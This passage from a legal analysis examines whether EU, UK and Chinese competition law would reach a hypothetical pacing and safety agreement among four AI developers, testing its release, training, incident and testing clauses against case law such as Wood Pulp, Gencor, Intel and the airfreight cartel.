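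The second question is harder for AI safety agreements because none of the four clauses sets a price, and two of them mostly require the parties not to do something. If the four developers had agreed on a price for API access, every invoice to the Munich insurer would charge that price, and the case would be like *Wood Pulp*.

### Agreeing not to sell

Suppose one of the four developers finishes a model in March, and the evaluator doesn't confirm until June that it has passed the test. A bank in Frankfurt that wants the model has to wait three months to buy it. It isn't obvious that the developer has done anything in the EU during that time.

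On one reading, withholding the model implements the agreement in the EU, because the release clause forbids sales everywhere and the developer carries out that promise in the EU by not selling there. The General Court, the EU's lower court, reasoned similarly in 2014. Intel had paid the computer maker Lenovo to delay some products worldwide, and the court treated Lenovo's failure to sell them as implementation in Europe.

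Wahl thought this was wrong, but his main objection would not help the four developers much. The Commission had accused only Intel, of abusing a dominant position, and the company that held back its products was Intel's customer. He wrote that if the Commission had instead accused both companies of an unlawful agreement under Article 101, it would have been correct to ask whether either party was meant to implement it in Europe. In the four-developer agreement, the parties themselves hold back their models.

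On the other reading, there is no act in the EU. Wahl required "an element of intra-territorial conduct", and he warned that if implementation were the only test, unlawful omissions such as refusals to deal and boycotts would escape EU law. He therefore argued for an effects test as well. Such omissions would hardly escape if staying out of a market counted as implementing an agreement there. *Wood Pulp* also fits this reading better, because the pulp producers implemented their agreement by selling.

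The second reading seems much more convincing for a model that never reaches the EU than for one that arrives late. When the evaluator approves the model in June, the developer starts selling it in Frankfurt on a date that depended on a condition agreed with its rivals. For a bank choosing a supplier, the date of availability is a commercial term much like the price. The Commission could say that the developers implemented the release clause with that first sale, and it would not need to argue that not selling for three months was an act.

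The Commission might also look for smaller acts on EU territory, such as a sales team in Paris turning away orders. This is a weaker basis, because *Wood Pulp* made the seller's local organisation irrelevant and it would be odd for jurisdiction over a worldwide release clause to depend on where a few salespeople are based.

The Court of Justice decided Intel's appeal on effects in 2017, so the disagreement about implementation remains open.

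### Running the four clauses through the test

**The release clause** is the most likely of the four clauses to satisfy the implementation test. All four developers sell in the EU, and the clause decides when each new model can go on sale there. Their best counterargument is that models that fail the safety test are never released, so those models have no EU sales.

**The training clause** is more doubtful. The parties comply with it in their data centres, and no customer's contract specifies how much compute is used to train a model. The pulp producers' equivalent would have been an agreement to run their mills in Canada and Finland below capacity while each set its own prices. The Commission could answer that producers implement an output limit by selling the reduced output. That argument is reasonable for pulp but weaker for AI, because a developer can sell access to a less capable model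 to as many customers as it likes. But if one of the four trained its models in Sweden, for example, it would be carrying out part of the clause inside the EU, whether or not it sold anything there.

**The incident clause** probably fails the test as written. In the pulp case, the information exchanges the European Commission relied on were about prices for shipments to Community buyers. A report that an agent has broken into an outside computer system isn't about a sale to anyone. If the reports also revealed launch dates and a rival used them to time its own European launch, the clause would start to govern EU sales. There would also be a link to the EU if staff there wrote or received the reports, since part of the conduct would then take place in the EU.

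**The testing clause** is only slightly connected to EU sales. Every new model the parties sell in the EU will have gone through the common test, but passing isn't a condition of sale. The connection would be closer if the parties also promised to sell only models that pass, or to give European customers the results in an agreed form.

The four developers have an agreement for the purposes of Article 101 as soon as they sign, but they may not yet have implemented any of it in the EU. If no party has a new model ready for another five months, the Commission would have to base jurisdiction on expected effects if it opened a file in the week of signature.

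### Effect on trade between member states

Article 101 also applies only if the agreement may affect trade between member states. The European Commission described this requirement in 1984 as the boundary between Community law and the law of the member states. People sometimes confuse it with the separate question of whether EU law reaches foreign companies. An agreement that concerned only Portuguese customers might be handled by the Portuguese authority under Portuguese law, whether the parties came from Porto or from California.

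The requirement is easy to meet. The European Court of Justice held in 1993 that it must be possible to foresee, with enough probability and from objective factors, that the agreement may influence the pattern of trade between states in a way that could hinder the single market. The influence can be indirect or potential. The Commission's guidelines also define "trade" broadly. According to a legal wiki from Freie Universität Berlin, the term covers more than the ordinary exchange of goods and services, and the guidelines deal specifically with imports and exports involving companies in third countries.

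Very small agreements are outside the requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *The European Commission Updates an Important Safe Harbor* sets out the Commission's thresholds. The Commission considers an agreement between competitors incapable of appreciably affecting trade between member states if it meets both of these conditions:

- the parties' combined share of any affected market within the EU is no more than 5%
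- their combined yearly EU turnover in the products concerned is no more than €40 million

The four developers' combined share of 80% is sixteen times the first threshold, and their combined EU sales of €16 billion are 400 times the second.

Exceeding the thresholds doesn't prove that an agreement affects trade between member states. The developers could argue that a worldwide delay treats every state alike and diverts no trade between them. The pulp case suggests this argument would fail. The producers' prices were also much the same across the Community, and the European Commission objected to that uniformity because it removed the incentive to move pulp between states.

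API access isn't as easily resold across borders, but many companies build it into products that are sold across them. The European Court of Justice held that fixing the price of an intermediate product can affect trade between states even if nobody trades that product between them, provided that it is the raw material for something marketed elsewhere in the Community. A Dutch company that builds legal software on one of the four developers' models and sells it in Belgium and Germany is in a similar position to a paper mill buying pulp, and if the model arrives three months late, the software may too.

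The thresholds can matter for smaller developers. Suppose two start-ups that make models for medical records agree to delay their next releases. Each has EU sales of €15 million in a market worth €1 billion. Their combined sales of €30 million and market share of 3% meet both conditions, so EU law would probably not apply, and the agreement would be left to national authorities. But if the Commission decided that medical-records models formed a separate market worth €100 million, the same sales would give them a 30% share and they would lose the protection.

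## Checking for qualified effects in the EU

Under the qualified effects test, the EU has jurisdiction over a clause if it is foreseeable that the clause will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, even if the parties never implement it there. The Commission needs to satisfy either this test or the implementation test, not both. For the four developers, the qualified effects test matters most for the training clause, because they may carry it out entirely in data centres outside Europe.

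### A platinum merger

The test took its present form in a merger case. Gencor, a South African mining company, and Lonrho, a British one, wanted to combine their South African platinum businesses. South Africa's competition authority had no objection. The European Commission prohibited the merger in 1996 because it expected the combined business and its rival Amplats to dominate the world platinum market together.

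In *Gencor v Commission* (1999, reproduced by Lexploria), the General Court (then the Court of First Instance) held that international law lets the EU apply its merger rules to a foreign deal if an immediate and substantial effect in the Community is foreseeable. Gencor had argued that the Commission had no power over an industry in South Africa. But Gencor and Lonrho each had sales of more than ECU 250 million in the Community, and their merger would have cut the number of South African platinum suppliers there from three to two.

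*Gencor* concerned a merger, so it left open whether the qualified effects test applied to agreements between competitors. Unlike an agreement, a merger permanently changes the structure of a market, and merger law has its own turnover thresholds. The Court of Justice accepted the test for conduct other than mergers only in 2017, in *Intel*.

### Intel's deals with Lenovo

In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for abusing a dominant position between 2002 and 2007. Intel had around 70% or more of the market for x86 processors, the type in most personal computers at the time, and AMD was its only significant rival. According to the Commission, Intel gave computer makers rebates for buying all or nearly all their processors from Intel, and paid some of them to delay, cancel or restrict products with AMD processors.

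Two of the deals were with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. In 2006 Intel paid Lenovo to postpone and then cancel two notebooks with AMD processors. In 2007 it offered Lenovo rebates for buying all its notebook processors from Intel. Intel made and sold the processors outside the EU, and Lenovo built them into computers in China, so Intel argued that the deals had too little connection to Europe.

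Lenovo had expected to sell only 5,400 of one delayed notebook and 4,250 of the other across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the last quarter of 2006. Nobody had established how many of those 9,650 notebooks would have gone to the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

The General Court nevertheless upheld the Commission's jurisdiction in 2014, mainly on the basis of effects. It found the effect of the 2006 deal immediate because, for a time, customers in the EEA couldn't buy a notebook they could otherwise have bought. It admitted that the numbers were modest, but it treated the deal as part of a large "single and continuous infringement", which is a series of acts that the law treats as one breach because they serve one plan. As a further ground, it held that the parties had implemented the deals in Europe.

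Advocate General Wahl agreed that effects could justify jurisdiction but thought the General Court had applied the test badly. It had asked how the deals changed Lenovo's plans rather than whether the deals made it harder for AMD to compete in Europe. It had also expected Intel to show that the notebooks were going elsewhere, although the Commission had the burden of proof. It had found the effect substantial only by also counting Intel's other conduct. Wahl advised the Court of Justice to accept Intel's objection to jurisdiction.

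The Court of Justice rejected the objection in its 2017 *Intel* judgment, reasoning that the qualified effects test, like the implementation test, is meant to prevent conduct outside the EU from harming competition inside it. It held that probable effects are enough and that Intel's conduct had to be judged as a whole. On the burden of proof, the Court noted that Lenovo had planned to sell the notebooks in a region of which the EEA is a very important part, and that Intel had only speculated that all of them were meant for sale outside the EEA.

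Intel did better on the rest of its appeal. The Court sent the case back because the General Court hadn't properly examined whether the rebates could harm competition, and in 2022 the General Court annulled the whole fine. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal against that ruling in October 2024, as IEU Monitoring (2024) reports. In 2023, while that appeal was pending, the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the payments to delay or restrict AMD-based products, including Lenovo's. In December 2025 the General Court upheld the new decision but cut the fine to about €237 million, partly because the payments had affected relatively few computers, a fact that hadn't helped Intel on jurisdiction.

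### Freight flown into Europe

The courts have since applied the test to a cartel. In 2010 the Commission fined a group of airlines about €790 million for coordinating fuel and security surcharges on cargo between 1999 and 2006. The airlines had also jointly refused to pay commission on those surcharges to freight forwarders, which arrange transport for the senders or buyers of goods. The General Court annulled the decision, in whole or in part, because its reasoning contradicted itself, and the Commission adopted a new one in 2017. Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call* reports that in 2022 the General Court upheld the new decision against seven of the 13 airlines or groups that had appealed, and partly annulled it for the other six.

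The argument about jurisdiction concerned flights into Europe. An airline flying cargo from Hong Kong to Frankfurt typically sells the space to a freight forwarder in Hong Kong, so it makes no sale to a European customer. The Commission argued that higher freight prices would make imported goods more expensive for people in the EEA. The airlines replied that the Commission also had to satisfy the implementation test.

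On 26 February 2026 the Court of Justice decided all 13 appeals. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Airfreight cartel* (2026), the General Court was entitled to rely on qualified effects alone. Only SAS Cargo won any relief, which was a correction to its fine.

The airlines had also argued that the Commission needed a full analysis of the cartel's effects on competition, with a defined market and a comparison with what would have happened without the cartel. Advocate General Rantos (2024), in *Air Canada v Commission*, thought they were confusing jurisdiction with illegality. The Court agreed in Lufthansa's case, the *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 26 February 2026* (2026). The Commission has to show foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects to establish jurisdiction, but this takes less evidence than proving that an agreement restricts competition by effect.

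AI developers therefore can't defeat jurisdiction just by pointing out that nobody knows how to define the market for frontier models. But to establish jurisdiction, the Commission still has to explain how a pacing agreement would affect the EU, even if it classifies the agreement as a restriction by object.

Lufthansa had reported the cartel and paid no fine, yet it fought the decision for almost nine years. It may have done so because national courts can't contradict a Commission decision, which makes it easier for customers to claim damages.

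### What counts as foreseeable

An effect is foreseeable if the parties should reasonably have expected it from practical experience, but not if it could result only from an extraordinary chain of events. In the air cargo case, the airlines raised their surcharges, the forwarders paid more for freight and charged their own customers more, and imported goods became more expensive. The Court of Justice accepted each step as probable without requiring anyone to measure how much of the increase reached consumers. It could rely on long experience that price fixing tends to raise prices, and on the economics of forwarding, where freight costs rise with each shipment.

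The airlines tried to break the chain by arguing that there was a waterbed effect, in which basic freight rates fall by as much as surcharges rise, leaving the total price unchanged. The argument is sound in principle, but the airlines never produced the expert opinions they had mentioned, and the General Court rejected it.

The best evidence on either side is likely to be in the AI developers' own files. Launch calendars, sales forecasts and board papers would show what the parties expected European customers to get, and when. The figures for Lenovo's notebooks were forecasts of this kind.

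Experience with price cartels made the air cargo effects foreseeable, but competition authorities have seen hardly any agreements to limit the compute used to train a model. The Commission would therefore have to support its prediction of such an agreement's effects with something more specific than a general rule about cartels.

### How soon is immediate

The General Court treated the effect of Gencor's platinum merger as immediate because, in its view, the merger would at once create conditions in which abuse was possible and made economic sense, even if no abuse happened for some time. Gencor had argued that the effect wasn't immediate, since the Commission expected the two platinum producers to become dominant only "in the medium term", once Russia had run down its stocks.

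The air cargo airlines similarly argued that an effect passing through freight forwarders is indirect. The General Court held that an intermediary does not in itself break the link between the cartel and the price of imported goods, and the Court of Justice found no error in that. A developer that supplies Europe only through an unrelated cloud reseller might avoid the implementation test, but it could still fall under the qualified effects test.

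"Immediate" therefore seems to depend more on how directly the effect follows from the conduct than on how soon it arrives. But an effect that will occur only if the parties make a further decision is much harder to call immediate. In *Gencor*, the court stressed that the dominant position would result from the market's characteristics and its changed structure rather than from the companies' later decisions.

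### How much is substantial

The courts have set no minimum percentage or sum. In *Gencor*, western Europe accounted for about 20% of world demand for platinum and Japan for roughly half. Gencor argued that its merger was therefore more Japan's concern than Europe's. The General Court replied that harm elsewhere does not prevent the Community from acting against harm to its own market. It also counted the European sales of Amplats, which was not a party to the merger, because the merger would have made Amplats and the merged company jointly dominant.

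Similarly, the four developers would gain little by arguing that the EU provides only a tenth of their sales, because their 80% share of the EU market is more important.

In the air cargo case, the General Court considered how long the conduct lasted, how serious it was and how widely it applied. The relevant period was 21 months for flights between the EU and countries outside the EEA, price fixing is among the most harmful restrictions, and the surcharges applied generally. The General Court also found that surcharges made up a significant part of the price of freight. Lufthansa objected that the fuel surcharge was only about 10% of what forwarders paid, and less than 5% in the first year it measured. The Court of Justice would not reopen the point because appeals to it are limited to questions of law.

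Wahl would have set a stricter limit. He wrote that conduct anywhere in the world will almost inevitably have some effect in the EU, and that more than 100 authorities now claim jurisdiction over anticompetitive practices. If each of them acted on minor effects, companies would face more and more overlapping and possibly conflicting rules. He doubted that a few thousand computers over a short period could be enough.

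### Judging conduct as a whole

Those few thousand computers were enough because the Court looked at all of Intel's conduct when it judged whether the effect was substantial. It accepted that the Lenovo deals were part of a strategy to shut AMD out of the most important sales channels.

Wahl's criticism of this approach is strong. He regarded the single and continuous infringement as a procedural rule that helps authorities prove long-running breaches, and thought it couldn't bring conduct within EU law that would otherwise be outside it. On his account, the General Court had added two foreign deals, each of which might have escaped EU law on its own, to conduct inside the EU and found the total significant. EU law could then cover almost anything a company with a large European infringement does elsewhere under the same plan, however little that adds to the effects in Europe.

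The Commission replied, and the Court agreed, that judging each part of a scheme separately would artificially split it into pieces that might each escape EU law. Suppose a company pays twenty computer makers to delay one product each, and each delay keeps 5,000 computers out of Europe. Each payment has little effect alone, but together they keep out 100,000 computers. If authorities had to judge every payment separately, the company could avoid EU law by keeping each deal small.

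The reply is convincing when small pieces together cause the harm, but less so when one large piece causes nearly all the harm in Europe and a foreign piece is simply attached to it. Wahl suggested a better way to handle the Lenovo deals. If losing Lenovo's business left AMD less able to develop and sell processors anywhere, the deals could have harmed competition in Europe even if none of the notebooks had been meant for Europe. The Commission would have had to prove this effect, but it would have given the deals a real link to the EU.

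*Intel* concerned the strategy of a single dominant company, and Lufthansa argued that the same approach should not apply to agreements between competitors. The General Court had applied that approach to the air cargo cartel in 2022. In Lufthansa's appeal, the Court of Justice did not need to decide whether this was right, because the effects of the inbound flights were sufficient on their own. Lufthansa's case should be read with two other judgments from the same day, *Cargolux Airlines International SA v European Commission* (2026) and *British Airways plc v European Commission* (2026), because their headings list the infringement "as a whole" among their subjects.

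### The release clause

The release clause easily satisfies the qualified effects test if it delays models that would otherwise have gone on sale in Europe. The parties knew when they signed that a customer such as the Frankfurt bank might have to wait three months for the evaluator. The delay follows directly from their promise, without any further decision not to sell, much as the missing notebooks followed from Intel's payments.

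The effect is probably substantial too. Suppose each developer expects a new model to bring in €300 million of additional EU sales in its first three months. One round of three-month delays would postpone €1.2 billion of sales, or 6% of the €20 billion market. By comparison, the Lenovo deal involved fewer than 10,000 notebooks.

The developers' best answer is that the clause caused little or none of the delay. If the EU's AI Act or a developer's own safety policy already required two months of testing, the clause adds only one month to the wait. If a model is so dangerous that its developer would have held it back anyway, the clause adds nothing. To support these arguments, the developers need evidence from before the agreement, such as a published policy that the developer had followed for earlier models, and not just a claim that a responsible company would have waited.

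Wahl objected about Lenovo that a change in one company's plans isn't the same as harm to competition. That objection is weaker here because the clause stops each developer from gaining customers by launching before its rivals, and speed is one of the main ways they compete.

### The training clause

The effect of the training clause depends on models that nobody has built yet. Suppose each developer starts with 100 units of compute and had planned to triple it every year, but the clause only allows doubling. After two years, each may use 400 units instead of 900. It's reasonable to expect weaker models as a result, but nobody can say which tasks they would fail at or what a European customer would have paid for better ones.

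The limit's effect depends on what the developers had planned. If each had intended to increase its compute by only 80% a year, it would have reached 324 units after two years, and a limit of 400 would have changed nothing. The Commission would therefore want to see budgets, chip orders and data-centre contracts from before the agreement.

The developers could also make a version of the waterbed argument. A company that can't buy more compute may put more effort into algorithms and data, so its models might improve nearly as fast as before. This is more plausible than it was for the airlines, because better algorithms can substitute for some compute. But a developer would find it awkward to argue this to the Commission after telling the public that it needs the clause to slow AI down.

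*Gencor* supports the Commission's case on immediacy. From the day the developers sign, each knows that its three main rivals can't outspend it by more than the agreed rate, so it has less reason to hurry. That change in incentives is immediate even if the first affected model is 18 months away. The developers could answer that a merger is permanent, while companies can leave a contract, and that the court in *Gencor* was applying rules designed to prevent future harm. They could add that AI changes too fast for anyone to predict a market 18 months ahead.

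A binding training limit agreed by companies with 80% of the EU market would probably satisfy the test, though this is much less certain than for the release clause. A limit that all four companies expected to stay under anyway probably would not satisfy it.

### The incident and testing clauses

On its own, the incident clause has little effect on the EU market. A warning that an agent has broken into an outside computer system may help the other three developers fix their own models, and European customers would lose nothing. As under the implementation test, this conclusion would change if the reports revealed launch dates.

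A shared safety test might cost each developer some money and take a few days. The effect is unlikely to be substantial unless smaller companies can't afford the test and customers expect every developer to pass it.

But the Commission might not consider these clauses in isolation. All four are in one contract with one declared purpose, so it could argue that they form a single scheme with a substantial effect in the EU. The argument is strong for the testing clause, because the release clause can't work without the test. It is weaker for the incident clause, which would be just as useful if nobody had agreed to delay anything. In *Intel*, each deal helped to exclude AMD, whereas a security warning does not help to hold back a model. This difference would largely disappear if the evaluator used the incident reports to decide which models to approve.

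Putting the clauses in separate documents would not be enough to have them assessed separately. Intel made deals with different companies, in different years and on different terms, but the Court still treated them as one strategy.

Jurisdiction over the incident clause would not make it illegal, so the main burden on the developers might be having to explain a harmless clause during an investigation of a more harmful arrangement.

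### A pledge with no deadline

Suppose the four chief executives announce at a summit that they will slow down together if AI becomes too dangerous. They set no date, no threshold and no limit. This may already be an agreement under Article 101, but it is much less clear that it has an immediate effect in the EU.

The pledge would probably change nothing for customers in Europe on the day of the summit. Models would arrive late only after the developers had decided that AI had become too dangerous and had worked out what slowing down meant and when to start. In *Gencor* the effect would have followed from the merger itself, but here it depends on those later decisions. If a competition authority relied on the pledge alone, the effects it alleged would be close to the hypothetical ones that Wahl thought insufficient.

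The answer could change even if the pledge's wording stayed the same. If one developer cancels a training run the following week and explains in an internal email that its rivals have promised not to take advantage, the pledge has begun to affect competition. The same would be true if the four developers postponed scheduled launches. A pledge with a definite trigger is riskier from the start, particularly if the parties expect to reach it soon. If they promise to pause at the first model that can copy itself to outside servers, and their own tests suggest that the next model will be able to, the lack of a deadline gives them little protection.

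## Checking whether UK law reaches the agreement

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lost the power to apply Article 101 when the UK left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020. A British case against the four developers would therefore depend on the Chapter I prohibition, whose territorial rule changed in 2025.

### From implementation to effects

Section 2 of the *Competition Act 1998* originally covered an agreement only if it "is, or is intended to be, implemented in the United Kingdom". The government wanted UK law to match EU law, so the section in effect put the ten-year-old *Wood Pulp* test into statute.

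EU law later accepted effects as a basis for jurisdiction too, but the UK statute stayed the same. This mattered less while Article 101 also applied in the UK. After 2020, companies could harm UK customers through an agreement carried out wholly abroad and have a good argument that they had broken no UK law. An agreement to limit training in Virginia data centres, for example, would have been hard to challenge under the old UK rule.

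The government consulted on closing this gap in July 2021. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Reforming competition and consumer policy* (2022) reports that most respondents supported the idea. The consultation also proposed covering abuses by companies that are dominant only in a market outside the UK. The government dropped that proposal because it was less clear that the existing rule left a significant gap.

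Section 119, which opens *Part 2 Competition* of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, made the change from 1 January 2025. The prohibition now covers an agreement that restricts competition within the UK, by object or effect, through one of two routes:

- **Implementation:** the parties have implemented the agreement in the UK or intend to, and it "may affect trade in the United Kingdom".
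- **Effects:** in any other case, the agreement is "likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within" the UK.

According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023), the second route is meant to protect UK businesses and consumers wherever the conduct takes place. The law still does not cover agreements implemented abroad that have only a minor effect in the UK.

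The change doesn't apply to agreements made before 1 January 2025. The old rule therefore still applies to the Seoul commitments of May 2024, while the new one applies to the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025. Section 119 has no provision for clauses added to an older agreement. The CMA would presumably treat an important addition, such as a training limit, as a new agreement.

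### Reading the new words

The 2021 consultation suggested "direct, substantial, and foreseeable" effects, which is close to the wording of the US statute. Parliament replaced "direct" with "immediate", the word used in the EU's qualified effects test, so UK courts will probably start from *Gencor* and *Intel*. Section 60A of the 1998 Act also requires them to avoid inconsistency with EU judgments from before the end of 2020, unless one of the listed reasons for departing from those judgments applies. This duty does not cover the air cargo judgments of 2026, but a UK court may still take them into account.

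The UK's effects route refers to an effect on trade, whereas the EU courts usually refer to effects in the EU more generally, and this difference could matter for AI. The developers could argue that slower training makes models less capable but leaves the amount of trade unchanged, since customers keep paying for their subscriptions. This argument seems weak, because Section 2 lists limits on "technical development" among its examples of prohibited agreements, and it would be odd if such limits hardly ever counted as affecting trade.

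### Demanding documents from abroad

The CMA's wider jurisdiction would be of little use without access to evidence, and the four developers would keep most of theirs in California. Section 26 of the 1998 Act allows the CMA to require "any person" to produce documents for an investigation. BMW and Volkswagen went to court over whether "any person" includes a company outside the UK.

In March 2022 the CMA began investigating whether carmakers had colluded over the recycling of old vehicles. It sent notices demanding documents from the BMW and Volkswagen groups, including their German parent companies, which had UK subsidiaries but no UK branch or office of their own. BMW's parent company refused and said that even voluntary compliance might breach German and EU data protection law. In December the CMA fined it £30,000, plus £15,000 for each further day it failed to comply. These were the maximum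 fines the law allowed, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *Bayerische Motoren Werke AG v Competition and Markets Authority*.

BMW appealed to the Tribunal, a specialist court for competition cases, and Volkswagen challenged its notice in the High Court. The two courts ruled for the carmakers in a single judgment in February 2023. The judges started from the presumption that Parliament does not legislate for people abroad unless it shows that it means to. They also objected to the CMA's reading as "aggressively extraterritorial", because a notice to one British subsidiary would bind every company in the group, including companies that had never heard of the investigation.

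The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision in January 2024. In *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft*, Flaux, Coulson and Green (2024) reasoned that the prohibition covered a cartel of US, Canadian and Japanese companies with no presence in the UK if they intended to implement it there. The power to demand documents exists to enforce that prohibition, and nothing in the power's wording gives it a narrower reach. A narrower reach would give conspirators a "perverse incentive" to organise their cartels offshore.

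The judges thought the CMA could deal with comity, the practice of considering another state's interests before acting, by choosing when to use the power. The CMA's barrister had accepted that raiding premises abroad was "out of the question" and that penalising a foreign company for ignoring a notice could be difficult. The lower court's concern about companies that knew nothing of the investigation was reasonable, but the law already protects anyone with a reasonable excuse for not complying.

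The Supreme Court gave permission for a further appeal, according to Hausfeld's *2024 Year in Review*, but never decided it. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) records that the CMA announced a settlement of the main case in April 2025, with fines totalling about £77.7 million. The CMA addressed its decision to British subsidiaries and to foreign parent companies, including Ford and General Motors in the United States. In June the two carmakers that had appealed to the Supreme Court withdrew their appeals, and the CMA cut BMW's penalty for withholding documents to zero. The Court of Appeal's ruling therefore stands, but it remains untested whether the CMA could collect such a penalty from a parent company that refused to pay.

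Parliament has since put the power into the statute. Schedule 13 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* added section 44B to the 1998 Act, which lets the CMA demand documents held abroad. It can send a notice to someone outside the UK if either of these conditions applies:

- the CMA is investigating that person's activities
- the person has a UK connection, which means being a UK national, living in the UK, being incorporated there or carrying on business there

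SCL's *Digital markets and competition law sections of DMCC Act in force* reports that the new rules on notices abroad took effect on 1 January 2025. If the CMA investigated the four developers, it could send each of them a notice, including by email, even if none had a UK office. The outside evaluator is harder to reach, because it meets neither condition if it works only in the United States and is not itself under investigation. But section 44B also preserves any other power the CMA has to send notices abroad, so the CMA could still try to rely on the Court of Appeal's broader reading of section 26.

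The fixed penalty for refusing has also risen, to as much as 1% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be €400 million for each of the four developers. The developers must also preserve relevant documents once they know or suspect that the CMA is investigating them or is likely to. According to the Department for Business and Trade, this duty could begin when they are tipped off that another party has gone to the CMA.

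### Claims by UK customers

Anyone who has lost money because of a breach, including a UK customer, can sue in the Competition Appeal Tribunal without waiting for the CMA. They can rely on an authority's decision or prove the breach themselves. A CMA decision that can no longer be appealed binds the Tribunal, but a European Commission decision in a new case doesn't, so customers relying on one would still have to prove that the agreement broke UK law.

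A claimant usually needs permission to serve a claim on a company in California. To get it, the claimant must show that there is a serious issue to be tried and that the UK is the right place to try it. Suing a British subsidiary that took part in the infringement can make this easier.

The leading case on indirect effects is *iiyama v Samsung* (2018). Companies in the iiyama group, which sells computer monitors, sued over cartels in screens and screen components. The alleged cartel members had sold the parts in Asia, where manufacturers built them into monitors that iiyama companies sold in Europe. High Court judges had mostly ruled against iiyama on territorial grounds in 2016. The Court of Appeal allowed the claims to continue because, after *Intel*, it was at least arguable that the cartels had immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. It did not decide whether iiyama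 would win at trial. The decision concerned Article 101, which English courts still applied at the time, but the UK statute now uses the same three adjectives, so the reasoning should carry over.

Suppose a hospital in Leeds buys scheduling software from a US company that built it on one of the four developers' models. The hospital has no contract with the developer, and the software improves more slowly because of the training clause. After *iiyama*, the developer would struggle to have the hospital's claim thrown out at the start merely because the hospital bought the software from another company.

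The hospital would still have to prove a loss and, like the *Buist* plaintiffs, would find it hard to show what it had missed.

Consumers could bring a collective claim, in which one representative sues for everyone in a class. An opt-out claim includes UK residents in the class unless they choose to leave. If 5 million subscribers each lost £1 of value a month for two years, the claim would be worth £120 million, although few would sue individually over £24. The Tribunal would first have to accept the *Buist* theory of harm.

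The 2024 Act also allows the Tribunal to make a binding declaration on how the law applies to particular facts, even if the claimant asks for no other remedy. This may be the most useful option against a pacing agreement, because a British software company could ask for a declaration that the release clause is void without calculating what the delay had cost it.

### Running the four clauses through the UK test

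Suppose each of the four developers has yearly UK sales of £600 million, and together they hold 80% of a £3 billion market.

**The release clause** satisfies the implementation route most easily. It forbids release anywhere in the world, so the parties intend to apply it in the UK, and delaying a model may affect trade there. If a court decided that withholding a model was not implementation, the CMA could use the effects route, for the same reasons as in the EU.

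**The training clause** probably satisfies the effects route if the limit is binding. The doubts about future models are the same as in the EU, and a small share of worldwide sales (here less than 2%) would again be a poor defence. The implementation route depends on where the four do the work. London is a major centre of AI research, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. If one of the four planned its training runs in a London laboratory, it would arguably be implementing part of the clause in the UK. The CMA would then need to show only that the clause may affect UK trade.

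The incident clause could also satisfy the implementation route if staff in London wrote or received the reports. To find the clause illegal, the CMA would still have to show that it restricted competition within the UK, and a security warning alone does not restrict competition.

**The testing clause** has little effect on UK trade by itself, but the car case suggests it could become a problem if the four developers also agreed not to advertise safety results better than a bare pass. The CMA found that the carmakers had agreed not to compete in advertising how recyclable their cars were, and the developers would be giving up competition on safety in much the same way.

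### Clauses caught in only one capital

As written, none of the four clauses is clearly covered by one law and permanently outside the other. The laws differ mainly in timing. In the week of signature, with no new model ready, the Commission would have to rely on expected effects, while the CMA could rely on the parties' intention to implement the release clause in the UK.

The answer could be different if the agreement changed. If the release clause delayed models in only the UK or only the EU, it would probably concern only that jurisdiction's authorities. If the developers had signed before 2025 and carried out the training clause entirely in the United States, EU law could still cover that clause because of its effects in the EU, but UK law could not.

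Small agreements can also fall under UK law alone. EU law would probably not cover the two start-ups with medical-records models because their sales and market share are small. UK law does not require an effect on trade between states, so the CMA could investigate the start-ups' agreement if they also sold to British hospitals and agreed to delay their models there.

As of early December 2026, the CMA appears to have made no public statement that year about AI developers coordinating on safety or pace. The developers can't treat its silence as approval. It could also act alongside the European Commission, as it did in the car case, when both opened investigations on the same day.

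## Checking whether Chinese and other Asian law reaches the agreement

The four developers sell to customers in the EU and the UK, which resolves much of the question of jurisdiction there. They may have no direct customers in China, because several leading US developers do not offer their models there. But China's rule on conduct abroad is broader than the EU's or the UK's.

### A rule without a threshold

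Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) covers monopolistic practices abroad "which eliminate or restrict competition in the domestic market of China". Unlike the EU's qualified effects test, it does not require the effect to be immediate, substantial or foreseeable, so on its face a small or distant effect is enough.

*我国反垄断法的域外适用* (2008), an article on applying China's Anti-Monopoly Law abroad, argued that the authorities should take comity into account and act only on effects that are direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable, which is the standard in the US statute. The legislature amended the law in 2022 without adding any such limit to Article 2.

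Article 2 may be harder to satisfy than the EU test in one respect. The European Commission needs less evidence to establish jurisdiction than to prove that an agreement restricts competition by effect. Article 2 separates the two issues less clearly, because harm to competition in China is both the basis for jurisdiction and part of the breach. A developer with no Chinese customers could argue that it has no competition there to restrict.

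The clauses readily fit Article 17, which lists prohibited agreements between competitors. A release clause limits sales. A training clause restricts the development of new products, and arguably the purchase of "new technologies or equipment", because a developer that must cap its compute will buy fewer chips. Article 19 forbids companies from organising a monopoly agreement or giving substantive help to those concluding one, so the outside evaluator could be liable if it helped to set up the release clause.

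To claim an exemption under Article 20, the parties must prove that the agreement serves a listed purpose, such as technical progress, common standards or the public interest. For most of these purposes, they must also prove that the agreement will not substantially restrict competition and can benefit consumers. Companies that had agreed to slow down together would find this difficult to prove, although shared tests might qualify as a common standard.

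### Regulators, fines and courts

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has enforced all of China's Anti-Monopoly Law since 2018. Before that, three agencies shared enforcement, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handled price cartels.

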